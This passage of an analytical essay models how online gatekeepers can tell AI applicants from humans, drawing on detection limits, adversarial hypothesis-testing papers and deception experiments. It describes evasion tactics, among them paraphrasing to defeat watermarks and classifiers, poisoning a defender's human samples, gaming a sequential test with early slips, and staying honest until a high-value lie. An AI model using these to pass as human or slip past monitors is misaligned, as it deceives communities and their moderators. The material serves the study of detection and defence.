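With b = 1, d = 4 and p = 0.9, K is 4/9, so an AI can give any answer up to 2.25 times as often as humans do. Suppose a moderator sorts reasons for joining into three kinds, with these invented frequencies:

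| Reason for joining | Humans | AIs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |
| Vague | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Joking | 20% | 10% | 2 |

The AIs imitate people poorly, writing vague reasons twice as often as people do, but they all get in because even a vague reason has a ratio above 0.44. At p = 0.99, an AI can give an answer almost 25 times as often as humans do and still get in. If 5 per cent of humans wrote only "networking", every AI could write it and the gatekeeper would still admit them.

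At p = 0.8, K is 1 and no answer may be more common among AIs than among humans. Both sets of frequencies add up to 100 per cent, so they must be identical, and only a perfect imitator is certain to get in. Below 0.8, K is above 1 and nothing guarantees entry, because adding up the condition over all answers gives 1 ≤ 1/K, which is false. This agrees with the cheap-talk result, in which a gatekeeper with a low prior refuses everybody even if the AIs imitate humans perfectly.

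The frequencies a(x) describe all the AIs that apply, so each AI's chances depend on what the others write. If spam bots start copying a joke that few people make, its ratio falls for every applicant who makes it, human or AI.

### The limit on any detector

The total variation distance between human and AI answers is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in the two groups. In the table, the difference is largest for "the reason is vague", at 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.3. Half the sum of the absolute differences in all the rows gives the same result, (20 + 30 + 10)/2 = 30 percentage points.

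A detector raises an alarm for some answers and not others, so "the detector raises an alarm" is also an event. The detector's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance. The earlier detector, with rates of 70 and 10 per cent, is possible only if the distance is at least 0.6. A better detector can approach this limit but not exceed it. To raise the limit, the gatekeeper has to observe more than the answers themselves, such as how long the applicant took to give them.

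The distance, T, also limits how much the gatekeeper can gain by reading the answers. Below the admission threshold, the gatekeeper gains most when some answers come only from humans. At most a share T of humans can give such answers, so admitting those applicants earns at most pbT. Above the threshold, the gatekeeper gains most when some answers come only from AIs, and refusing the applicants who give them saves at most (1 − p)dT. At p = 0.8, both limits are 0.8T, or 0.48 for a distance of 0.6. The three detectors of quality 0.6 in the earlier comparison all earned exactly 0.48 at this prior.

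An AI can be refused even when the distance is small. Suppose it answers just like a human 99 per cent of the time and otherwise prints an error message that no human would write. The distance is only 0.01, but the gatekeeper refuses the AI whenever the message appears, however high the prior. Conversely, an AI can be certain to get in at p = 0.9 with a distance as large as 5/9, or about 0.56, for example by giving only answers that make up 4/9 of what humans write.

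### Many small differences

Suppose humans make a certain slip, such as leaving out a comma, in 30 per cent of their answers, and an AI makes it in 20 per cent (both rates are invented). The total variation distance for one answer is 0.1. An answer with the slip has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and an answer without it has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. Neither answer would change the decision of a gatekeeper with p = 0.5 or p = 0.9.

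If the answers are independent, their ratios multiply, and the evidence depends only on the number of slips. In 200 answers, a human makes 60 slips on average and an AI makes 40. The standard deviations are

√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.48 for a human and √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 5.66 for an AI.

With this many answers, the number of slips roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The gatekeeper sets a cut between 40 and 60 and admits applicants with more slips than that. The two error rates are equal if the cut lies the same number of standard deviations, z, below 60 as above 40, which gives

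z = (60 − 40)/(6.48 + 5.66) ≈ 1.65.

A normal variable is more than 1.65 standard deviations below its average about 5 per cent of the time, and more than 1.65 above it equally often. The cut is at 49.3 slips, so a gatekeeper who requires at least 50 refuses about 5 per cent of the humans and admits about 5 per cent of the AIs. The total variation distance between whole sets of 200 answers is therefore about 0.9 or more, although it is only 0.1 for each answer.

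| Independent answers | z | Each error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 200 | 1.65 | 5% |
| 400 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 800 | 3.30 | 0.05% |

Equal error rates aren't the best choice if false admissions are more harmful. With p = 0.5 and d = 4, the likelihood ratio for the whole set reaches 4 at 53 slips. Requiring 53 slips turns away about 12 per cent of humans but admits only 1.4 per cent of AIs, and the average payoff rises from 0.38 to 0.41.

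With p = 0.9, the gatekeeper requires 49 slips, so even a large change in the prior barely moves the cutoff. A high prior therefore stops helping a poor imitator once the gatekeeper has enough evidence. At p = 0.9, the share of AIs that get in falls from 100 per cent after one answer to about 7 per cent after 200.

Answers from the same applicant are rarely independent, because some people are careful and others are careless. If every pair of an applicant's answers has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the slip count grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The 200 answers then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and each error rate rises from 5 to about 31 per cent.

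Asking more questions hardly helps, since even unlimited answers would leave both error rates near 30 per cent. A correlation of 0.05 means that slip rates vary from person to person around 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and from AI to AI around 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 9. With unlimited answers the gatekeeper would learn the applicant's slip rate exactly, but a rate of 25 per cent could belong to a human who slips less than average or an AI that slips more. An operator can create this overlap on purpose by giving each AI a personality with its own slip rate.

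A gatekeeper can also detect an AI if its answers aren't correlated the way human answers are. If people make more slips as they get tired, an AI that makes the right number of slips but spreads them evenly through the conversation doesn't look human to a gatekeeper who checks when the slips occur.

### An AI that edits its answers

In the calculation above, the AI kept its slip rate of 20 per cent even though the slips revealed that it was an AI. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) studies an imitator that adapts. In its source identification game, a defender receives a sequence of n symbols and decides whether it came from a known source, X. An attacker takes a sequence from another source, Y, and alters it so that the defender will attribute it to X. In an access game, X is the human source, Y is the AI, and each symbol records whether an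 answer contains a slip.

The defender's false-alarm probability must be at most 2^(−λn), where λ is a fixed positive number, so false alarms become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer. The attacker may alter the sequence by at most L per symbol on average. If each altered answer counts as 1, L = 0.1 lets the AI alter one answer in ten. Within these limits, the attacker tries to maximize the share of altered sequences that pass, and the defender tries to minimize it.

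The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs, not at the order, and measures how far the observed frequencies P are from the human frequencies P_X with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(i) log₂[P(i)/P_X(i)].

The probability that a human produces the frequencies P is roughly 2^(−nD). To stay within the false-alarm limit, the defender must accept sequences with D below λ, apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows. Accepting any others would only help the attacker. Barni and Tondi prove that, for long sequences, accepting only these sequences is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the defender's best choice whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best response is to bring the frequencies as close to the human ones as L allows.

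The defender's rule doesn't depend on Y, so a moderator who followed it would need to know how people write but wouldn't have to study every new AI model. In the slip example, an AI that alters nothing has a D of about 0.037, so a defender whose λ is below that will eventually catch it.

The indistinguishability region is the set of sources that the attacker can disguise well enough to be accepted. The probability of missing the attacker falls exponentially as the sequence grows if Y is outside the region, but not if Y is inside it. The defender can shrink the region by choosing a smaller λ, but the false alarm probability then falls more slowly. As λ approaches zero, the region shrinks to the sources within a distance L of X. The distance is the earth mover distance from optimal transport theory. If we picture the frequencies as piles of earth, it is the least work needed to rearrange the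 AI's piles to match the human ones.

Barni and Tondi call this distance the security margin, because the defender can reliably tell the sources apart as long as L is smaller. If every alteration counts equally, the margin equals the total variation distance, which is 0.1 in the slip example. By adding a slip to one in eight of its slip-free answers, the AI alters a tenth of its answers and slips 30 per cent of the time. The gatekeeper then cannot identify the AI from the frequencies of its answers, however many they collect. If the AI can make only half as many alterations, its slip rate reaches 25 per cent, and the gatekeeper needs about 860 answers instead of 200 to bring both error rates down to 5 per cent.

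The AI has to choose carefully which answers to alter. If it reversed a random tenth of them, it would remove some slips as well as add others, and its slip rate would be only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. Barni and Tondi use a similar comparison to distinguish security against an attacker from robustness to random noise of the same size.

The margin also depends on how the game measures alterations. Suppose humans take 10, 20 or 30 seconds to answer, equally often, and the AI is always ready after 10. The AI can match human timing with the least delay by leaving a third of its answers alone, delaying a third by 10 seconds and delaying the rest by 20. The security margin is therefore 10 seconds if the game limits the average delay, or 20 seconds if it limits the largest single delay. Barni and Tondi show that the same disguise is best under both kinds of limit.

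The game leaves out some of the gatekeeper's options, such as checking the order of the AI's slips, which could expose an AI that matches every frequency. The limit L also needs a justification. It makes sense for a photo forger, because too many changes would spoil the picture, and for a spam bot, whose message still has to advertise something. But an AI that only needs an account has no original message to preserve, so it can change its answers freely if it knows what people would write.

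### Learning from examples of human behaviour

Neither side is likely to know the human frequencies exactly. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) studies a game in which the defender and the attacker know X only from samples, such as past applications that people wrote. The defender checks whether a single source could plausibly have produced both the sample and the new sequence. This is again a dominant strategy, but the defender must now accept more sequences, so for the same λ and L the indistinguishability region is larger than when both sides know X.

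The region is the same size whether the attacker has the defender's sample or a separate one, so a gatekeeper gains no lasting advantage from keeping human records secret if the AI's operator can collect similar ones elsewhere. The length of the record does matter, because if it is very short compared with the sequence under test, the defender can't rule out that the two came from the same source and has to accept everyone.

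In the 2014 paper, Barni and Tondi show that the security margin is still the earth mover distance when both sides learn from samples. Having only samples makes the defender's errors fall more slowly, but it doesn't reduce how much the AI has to alter its answers.

This changes if the attacker can tamper with the records. A server takes this risk if it learns how people write from its own members and some of them are AIs. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017), the attacker adds fake samples to the defender's record of X. The defender knows what share of the record may be fake, but not which samples are.

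If humans slip in 30 per cent of their answers and the AI in 20 per cent, the AI doesn't need to alter its answers once 9 per cent of the record is fake. Suppose the server has 909 answers from humans, 273 of them with slips, and the attacker adds 91 fakes without slips. The record now has 273 slips in 1,000 answers. As far as the defender knows, the 91 fakes could all be among the answers with slips. The human slip rate would then be (273 − 91)/909, or 20 per cent, which is the AI's rate. An attacker who can choose which genuine samples to replace needs to fake only 5 per cent of the record.

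### How many samples an imitator needs

In *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks*, Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues (2020) drop the limit on alterations, arguing that generative models are now so good that the only realistic limit on an impersonator is how much information it has. In their game, an authentication system checks whether an applicant is a particular person. The system has k registered samples from that person, such as photographs, and the applicant must present n new ones. An attacker has m leaked samples from the same person. Genuine applicants and attackers are equally common, and the system's goal is to be right as often as possible.

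If n is no larger than m, the attacker can present leaked samples. Because these are genuine and the system hasn't seen them before, the system can do no better than guess. If n is larger than m, the attacker has to invent some samples, and the system has a chance of detecting them.

Mor and colleagues solve the game exactly for samples that follow a normal distribution with an unknown average. The best attack is to generate new samples and shift them all so that their average exactly matches that of the leaked samples. The leaked average is already an imperfect estimate of the unknown one, and drawing new samples around it without this shift would add a second error, because their average would differ from the leaked one by chance. The system's best defence is to compare the average of the applicant's n samples with the registered average and accept the applicant if the two are close enough.

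This defence works because the average of n genuine samples has a variance proportional to 1/n, while the attacker's average has a larger variance, proportional to 1/m. Suppose 10 samples have leaked, and the system requires 40 and has enough registered samples to determine the person's true average. By the formulas of Mor and colleagues, the system is right 66 per cent of the time if each sample measures one trait, and 93 per cent if it measures ten independent traits. With ten traits and only five registered samples, half as many as the attacker has, the system is still right 62 per cent of the time.

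A gatekeeper in the access game accepts any human, which makes imitation easier. If thousands of people have answered a question online, an AI can copy a real person's answer. The gatekeeper can make copying harder by asking new questions or searching for copied answers. Mor and colleagues' game applies more directly to an AI that takes over an existing member's account. If the member has published 500 posts, the gatekeeper learns little by asking for three more in the same style. However, Mor and colleagues' result assumes that samples are interchangeable, and the AI may have no old post to reuse if the gatekeeper asks about something that happened that morning.

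### The dispute over detecting AI-written text

In 2023, two papers reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether detectors can recognise AI-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on the AUROC, a common measure of detector quality. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher "AI" score than a random human text, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. If T is the total variation distance between human and AI texts, then

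AUROC ≤ 1/2 + T − T²/2.

The proof starts from the fact that any detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most T, and can't exceed 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate, so it can't exceed the area under this upper limit, which is the right-hand side of the formula. With T = 0.1, even the best detector scores at most 0.595, and a score of 0.9 requires a distance T of at least 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that T may shrink as language models improve. They support this with simulated data and estimates, but acknowledge that the distance between real text distributions is difficult to measure.

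They also attacked existing detectors by having another language model paraphrase AI-written passages several times. The passages were about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The table shows how many AI passages two detectors flagged when they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio, human to AI, when the detector does not flag a passage.

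| Detector | Caught before | Caught after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 99.3% | 9.7% | 141 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's trained classifier | 100% | 60% | no limit | 2.5 |

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output to increase its distance from human text. With p = 0.5 and d = 4, a gatekeeper needs a ratio of 4. Before the paraphrasing attack, either detector was good enough for the gatekeeper to open the gate, but neither was afterwards. Human raters gave 89 per cent of the paraphrased passages high marks for grammar or text quality, so paraphrasing did little harm to the writing. An operator can also avoid the watermark by using a model without one.

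Although these detectors failed, the paraphrased passages still differed considerably from human writing. For detectors that measure how predictable a text is to a language model, paraphrasing lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.252, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. At that level, a detector usually gives the human text the higher "AI" score, so a gatekeeper who knew about the paraphrasing could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.748. By the formula above, this requires a total variation distance of at least 0.29.

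*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues the opposite by considering several samples from the same source. If the samples are independent and T is above zero, the distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, and the limit on the AUROC rises with it. In the slip example, the limit is 0.595 for one answer. For 200 answers, the distance is about 0.9 and the limit is about 0.995, and counting slips alone achieves an AUROC of 0.99.

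The two results are compatible because they apply the same formula to different amounts of text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the first conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the length of the text and the number of samples. The second conclusion also has limits. If an AI imitates people perfectly, T is zero for any number of samples. If the imitation is very good but imperfect, the detector needs a lot of text, because halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Sentences in one text also share an author and a subject, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent sentences.

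A moderator reading a two-sentence reason for joining is therefore close to the case that Sadasivan and colleagues describe. A moderator who looks at the hundreds of posts an account has made since joining is much more likely to find a small difference, unless the operator has also worked to remove it.

The paraphrasing experiments mainly used OPT, a family of language models from 2022, so the catch rates are weak evidence about AIs at a gate in 2026. The more recent studies discussed earlier provide only indirect evidence. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found differences between models and people, while the classifier in *RogueAI* (2026) only distinguished one AI from another. Neither study tested an AI that an operator had trained to remove such differences.

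## Longer conversations and trust built before a deception

A gatekeeper who asks every applicant 200 questions often has enough evidence long before the last one. In a conversation, the gatekeeper can weigh the evidence after each answer, then stop if it is strong enough or choose the next question based on what the applicant just wrote.

### When to stop asking

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide when to stop collecting evidence. His sequential probability ratio test can be applied to the earlier example, in which humans make a certain slip in 30 per cent of their answers and an AI makes it in 20 per cent. The test has four steps.

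1. The gatekeeper chooses which error rates to tolerate, say 5 per cent false admissions and 5 per cent false refusals.
2. These rates set two bounds for the likelihood ratio. The upper bound is (1 − false-refusal rate)/(false-admission rate), or 0.95/0.05 = 19. The lower bound is (false-refusal rate)/(1 − false-admission rate), or 1/19.
3. The gatekeeper asks a question and adds the logarithm of the answer's likelihood ratio to a running total, which starts at 0. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A slip adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and an answer without one subtracts about 0.13.
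4. If the total reaches ln 19, or about 2.94, the gatekeeper admits the applicant. If it falls to −2.94, the gatekeeper refuses. Otherwise the gatekeeper asks another question.

A gatekeeper who tolerated 10 per cent false refusals would use bounds of 18 and about 0.105, the figures in a worked example in *ConSol* (2025). Whatever the error rates, the upper bound should be at least the ratio the gatekeeper needs for admission, which is 4 when p = 0.5 and d = 4.

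In the slip example, the rule amounts to counting slips. The gatekeeper admits an applicant whose slips exceed a quarter of the number of answers by about five and a half, and refuses one whose slips fall below a quarter by the same margin.

| Answers so far | Refuse | Ask another question | Admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 slips | 1 to 11 | 12 or more |
| 50 | 6 or fewer | 7 to 17 | 18 or more |
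| 100 | 19 or fewer | 20 to 30 | 31 or more |
| 200 | 44 or fewer | 45 to 55 | 56 or more |

A human's total rises by 0.028 per answer on average. It ends at the upper bound 95 per cent of the time and at the lower bound 5 per cent, so its average final value is 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65. The conversation therefore lasts about 2.65/0.028, or 94 answers, for a human and about 103 for an AI. A fixed list needs 200 answers for the same error rates.

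Wald's test shortens the conversation for clear cases. A fixed list of questions has to be long enough to sort out applicants whose answers are ambiguous, and every applicant has to answer all of it. With Wald's test, only the ambiguous applicants get a long conversation. Someone who slips in about a quarter of their answers has to give about 160 answers on average, and a few conversations go well past 200. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

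That proof assumes exact bounds, but the formulas in step 2 are approximate because the total usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) warns that these widely used formulas guarantee neither the chosen error rates nor the shortest test.

Conversations also violate the assumption that answers are independent. According to *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026), a test with two bounds is then no longer the best in general. The test can also give a wrong result with high confidence when a person is unusual. For example, a careful human who slips in only 15 per cent of their answers would get in less than 1 per cent of the time.

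### What to ask next

Wald's test repeats one kind of question, but a gatekeeper can switch between kinds. Suppose that 10 per cent of humans and 1 per cent of AIs answer question A with a complaint, while 1 per cent of humans and 10 per cent of AIs answer question B with a neat list (these rates are invented). If the applicant is human, question A adds 0.14 to the total on average and question B adds 0.07. If the applicant is an AI, question A subtracts 0.07 on average and question B subtracts 0.14. A gatekeeper should therefore ask questions like A when leaning towards "human" and questions like B when leaning towards "AI". Asking the wrong kind throughout would take roughly twice as many questions.

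Follow-up questions also make it harder for an AI to pass as human by copying real people's answers. If a copied answer mentions a summer job in a bakery, the gatekeeper can ask what time the shift started and who had the keys, and there may be no published answer to copy. The AI then has to invent details that fit everything it has already written.

### An AI that knows the bounds

An AI that knows the likelihood ratios can keep the same running total as the gatekeeper. If it can also slip whenever it likes, it can slip in each of its first eight answers, which adds 8 × 0.41, or about 3.2, to the total, and the gatekeeper lets it in. Only about one human in 15,000 would begin that way. The ratio of 1.5 for a slip was correct for AIs that slip a fifth of the time, but not for AIs that slip on purpose. A gatekeeper who expected this trick would treat eight slips in a row as a sign of an AI.

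Early stopping also helps an AI that can alter only some of its answers. If Barni and Tondi's attacker could alter only a tenth of its answers, it could alter 20 in a list of 200. An AI free to make all its alterations at the start needs only six or seven of them to turn its first eight answers into slips.

The AI is much weaker if the limit applies to each answer separately. Suppose that it can never raise its chance of slipping above 25 per cent. The gatekeeper should then compare humans with the closest imitation the AI can manage, so that a slip multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.7/0.75, or about 0.93. However the AI times its slips, the average factor per answer is at most

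0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 1.

The ratio starts at 1, is never negative and cannot grow on average. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, since a greater chance would push its average above 1. With an upper bound of 20, the AI gets in at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever timing it chooses. But this bound requires longer conversations, about 420 answers for a typical human instead of 94.

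*Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (2013) proves a more general result about an adversary who sees all the past observations before choosing how to produce the next one. The result applies when the distributions available to each side form a closed convex set, which roughly means that the set includes its own edges and all mixtures of its members. Seeing the past observations then doesn't make a long test any harder, because the probability of error falls as fast as if the adversary had chosen the closest imitation in advance.

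An AI can also try to avoid a verdict by slipping only when its total nears the lower bound. The gatekeeper therefore needs a maximum number of questions and a rule for applicants who reach it. The AI gains nothing by stalling if the rule is to refuse them.

### Conversation games

Most of the games so far reduce an applicant's words to a few categories. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (Aryan, 2025) instead models each utterance as a move. A conversation game is a game in extensive form, meaning it can be drawn as a tree with a branch for every possible move at every point. Players may have private types, they update their beliefs as they listen, and their payoffs depend on how the conversation turns out.

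Aryan focuses on what he calls verdict games, in which two players take turns adding text, up to a maximum length, to a shared transcript. After each exchange, a judge reads the whole transcript and either returns one of two verdicts or lets the conversation continue, up to a maximum number of rounds. The judge is "non-strategic", meaning that it follows a fixed rule for turning transcripts into verdicts and has no payoff of its own.

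The Turing test fits this description if the players are an interrogator and a witness, the witness's type is human or machine, and an AI-detection system acts as the judge. The interrogator gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 if there is no verdict. The witness loses 1 if the verdict is "machine" and gains 1 if it is "human" or if the conversation ends without a verdict, so a machine in this version of the test benefits from stalling.

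The appropriate solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but finding one is impractical because a player can say almost anything at every turn. Aryan suggests considering only the most natural replies or a few broad strategies, such as pressing for details or looking for contradictions, and exploring the game tree by sampling.

One experiment simulates a court case instead of a Turing test. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the prosecutor, the defendant and the judge. The defendant is told to hide his guilt, and the evidence against him includes fingerprints, a torn jacket and witnesses who saw him. A naive prosecutor asks simple, direct questions, while a strategic one first simulates ten conversations and picks the question most likely to convince the judge. In 100 trials of each kind, the strategic prosecutor won 64 per cent and the naive one 27 per cent.

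The gap is far too large to be chance, but the design favours a prosecutor who searches, because the judge's instructions created a weak spot to find by putting special weight on vague answers about the witnesses who had seen the defendant. All the defendants were guilty, so the results don't show how often the same questions would convict an innocent person. A gatekeeper would need to know that, because a question that makes humans and AIs look equally suspicious has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart.

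In the experiment, the questioner plans ahead. An AI facing a gatekeeper could use the same method to choose its answers, by simulating how the gatekeeper would react to ten drafts and sending the best. The operator who tests applications on a private copy of the detector does something similar.

A fixed judge is easy to exploit because it never changes how it interprets an answer. Suppose that 80 per cent of humans and 10 per cent of AIs (invented rates) tell a childhood story when asked about themselves, and the judge admits everyone who does. With p = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 4, the gatekeeper earns 0.2 per applicant. If every AI then learns to tell a story, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 0.8. A gatekeeper who noticed this would stop admitting applicants for their stories, but the fixed judge continues to do so, and the gatekeeper loses 1.6 per applicant.

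The assumption also treats the person who asks the questions and the person who decides as different people. A moderator does both, and can ask another question because they are still in doubt. Aryan acknowledges that the model has difficulty with judges who ask their own questions and with people who begin to suspect mid-conversation that they are talking to a chatbot. He contrasts the model with research on strategic classification, where whoever controls the classifier tries to counter manipulation.

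Still, many websites rely on detectors that stay the same for months, and the model suits them well. A fixed rule can even help a gatekeeper who chose it with the AI's response in mind, as with the rule that admitted 49 per cent of applicants who raised no alarm. Verdict games take the rule as given, so they can show how an AI would exploit it but not which rule the gatekeeper should have chosen.

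### Honesty that pays for a later lie

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, a deceiver can behave well until deception is most valuable. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested this with students in Paris in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*. In their experiment the machines were honest and the humans were the deceivers, the reverse of the roles in an access game.

Each sender is paired with the same receiver for 20 periods. In each period, the computer draws 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows it to the sender, who tells the receiver "0" or "1", truthfully or not. The receiver picks any number from 0 to 1 and then learns the truth. The receiver earns 100(1 − e) points and a human sender earns 100e, where e is the squared difference between the receiver's number and the truth. The fifth period counts five times as much as the others.

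Each session had ten receivers, eight human senders and two machines that always told the truth. The receivers knew these proportions. They also knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, because the rules required 9 to 11 lies in 20 messages. They didn't know how senders earned points.

A single lie reveals that the sender is human. From then on, the receiver's best choice is 0.5, which gives the sender 25 points in an ordinary period and 125 in the fifth. In what Ettinger and Jehiel call the deceptive tactic, the sender tells the truth four times, like a machine, and lies in the fifth period.

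The usual theoretical prediction for such a game is the sequential equilibrium, which is closely related to the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, human senders cannot all use the deceptive tactic. If they did, the receiver would learn nothing about the sender's type from four truthful messages and would expect a lie in the fifth period with probability 0.8. The tactic would then earn only 20 points over the five periods, while a sender who lied immediately would earn 300. Human senders therefore randomise, lying in the first period with probability 0.48. Those who have not yet lied do so with probabilities 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18 in the next three periods. The rest lie in the fifth, so about 15 per cent of human senders should use the deceptive tactic.

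In the experiment, about 28 per cent of human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth. Since four fifths of the senders were human, they made up about 22 per cent of all senders, more than the 20 per cent that were machines. This can't happen in a sequential equilibrium. A receiver who had heard four truthful messages and understood the senders' behaviour would think a lie more likely than not in the fifth period and would lean towards the opposite of the message, so the sender would do better to tell the truth.

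The tactic also worked, earning about 360 points over the first five periods, compared with less than 300 for senders who lied earlier. In equilibrium, all the strategies senders use should earn the same. The earnings differed because receivers should have become much more suspicious in the fifth period, but on average they trusted an apparently honest sender about as much as in the fourth.

### Why the receivers trusted too much

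Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with their earlier theory of players who know only how others behave on average. In this game, such a "coarse" receiver assumes that human senders lie half the time in every period, so each truthful message makes the sender seem more likely to be a machine.

| Truthful messages so far | Coarse receiver's probability of a machine | Expected chance that the next message is a lie |
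|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Against this receiver, a sender who uses the deceptive tactic earns 36 points in the first four periods and 405 by lying in the fifth. A sender who lies from the start earns 111 points in the first four periods and 125 in the fifth. Early honesty therefore loses 75 points over the first four periods but gains 280 in the fifth.

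The model fits best when a quarter of the players on each side reason fully and three quarters reason coarsely. The researchers chose this share to match how often senders used the deceptive tactic, so that match alone is weak support for the model. The receivers' behaviour is better evidence. Of those who had heard four truthful messages, nearly 60 per cent became steadily more trusting through the fifth period, as coarse receivers should. Another 24 per cent became more trusting until the fourth period and then turned cautious. Over the five periods, the first group earned roughly 620 points and the second about 700. A receiver who ignored every message and always picked 0.5 would have earned 675, more than the first group.

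The researchers also varied the game. The table gives the share of human senders who used the deceptive tactic.

| Version | Sequential equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 28% |
| Only one sender in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 25% |
| The fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know how senders earn points | 15% | about 20% |
| The game ends after the fifth period | 15% | 5% |

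Coarse reasoning predicts about 27 per cent in the first three versions, which is close to the result in two of them. When receivers knew what the senders wanted, the tactic earned roughly 100 points more than other strategies in the first two rounds but no more in the last three, so experience seems to help receivers who understand the other side's motive. Neither theory explains the result in the version that ended after the fifth period, and Ettinger and Jehiel admit that they have no good explanation for it. This version resembles the use of a throwaway account, which its operator abandons after doing the damage. An operator who has calculated what the tactic earns may be less hesitant to use it than the students were.

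### How much honesty a deceiver needs

*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) uses the term "strategic honesty" for truthful signals that build trust for a later deception. In its model, which the researchers tested in an online experiment, success depends above all on the receiver's willingness to believe the sender. Consistent honesty increases that willingness and attempts to deceive easily undermine it, so a sender who wants to deceive has a reason to be honest most of the time.

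Hu and Lim (2024), in *The art of deception*, measured a similar effect with 1,023 people who solved 30 arithmetic problems under time pressure. Each problem had four possible answers, one highlighted. The highlighted answer was correct in 0 to 80 per cent of the problems, depending on the participant. People followed the highlighting more often when it had been more accurate, but a more accurate source also has fewer chances to mislead.

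Suppose, as a simple invented model, that people follow a source exactly as often as it is right. If the source is right in a share s of problems, it misleads people in s(1 − s) of them. This is 16 per cent when s is 0.8, and it peaks at 25 per cent when s is 0.5. A deceiver who values every lie equally should therefore be honest about half the time. If one lie is worth far more than the rest, as in Ettinger and Jehiel's fifth period, the deceiver can be honest on all the other occasions and lose little.

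### Checking once or continuing to check

A gatekeeper who checks applicants only on entry gathers all the evidence when an AI has the strongest reason to act human. Once admitted, the AI can stop imitating people, and the gatekeeper never revises the estimate of how likely it is to be human.

Continuing checks can change this even if each one is weak. Suppose an account lasts 20 weeks. A human brings a benefit of 0.05 per week and an AI does harm of 0.2 per week, which add up to the usual b = 1 and d = 4. At the end of each week, a check removes 25 per cent of the remaining AIs and mistakenly removes 1 per cent of the remaining humans (all these numbers are invented). The average harm from an admitted AI then falls from 4 to 0.80, while the average benefit from a human falls only from 1 to 0.91. This lowers the admission threshold from 0.8 to 0.47, so at p = 0.5 the gatekeeper can admit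 everybody without asking any questions and gain about 0.06 per applicant.

False alarms accumulate when a gatekeeper repeats a check. A weekly test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans would flag 64 per cent at least once in 20 weeks. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a test that can run indefinitely without this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1, compares each new text from an account with a text known to be human, and bets that they will differ. The test flags the account if the stake reaches 20. If the account belongs to a human, the gambler doesn't profit on average, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent. If a language model writes the texts and they differ from human ones, the stake eventually reaches 20.

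The guarantee requires all of an account's texts to come from the same distribution. If an AI imitates people perfectly for months and then sends every member a fraudulent link, the test cannot detect it until the link arrives. Continued checks help against harm spread over time, but a single harmful act can happen before any check could detect the AI.

For rare, high-stakes decisions, the gatekeeper should instead raise the threshold. Suppose a member's record has brought the posterior to 0.95. That is enough for ordinary posting at d = 4, but if the harm of making an AI a moderator is 99 times the benefit of making a human one, the threshold is 0.99. The record may also be weaker evidence than it appears. If every AI that wants to become a moderator behaves well until it succeeds, a year of good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't raise the posterior.

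Like the costly tasks discussed earlier, a waiting period before members can do anything important makes it more expensive to build trust through honest behavior. But if a well-behaved account costs an operator one cent a week and the privilege is worth $2, the wait would have to last 200 weeks to deter the AI, and few humans would wait that long.

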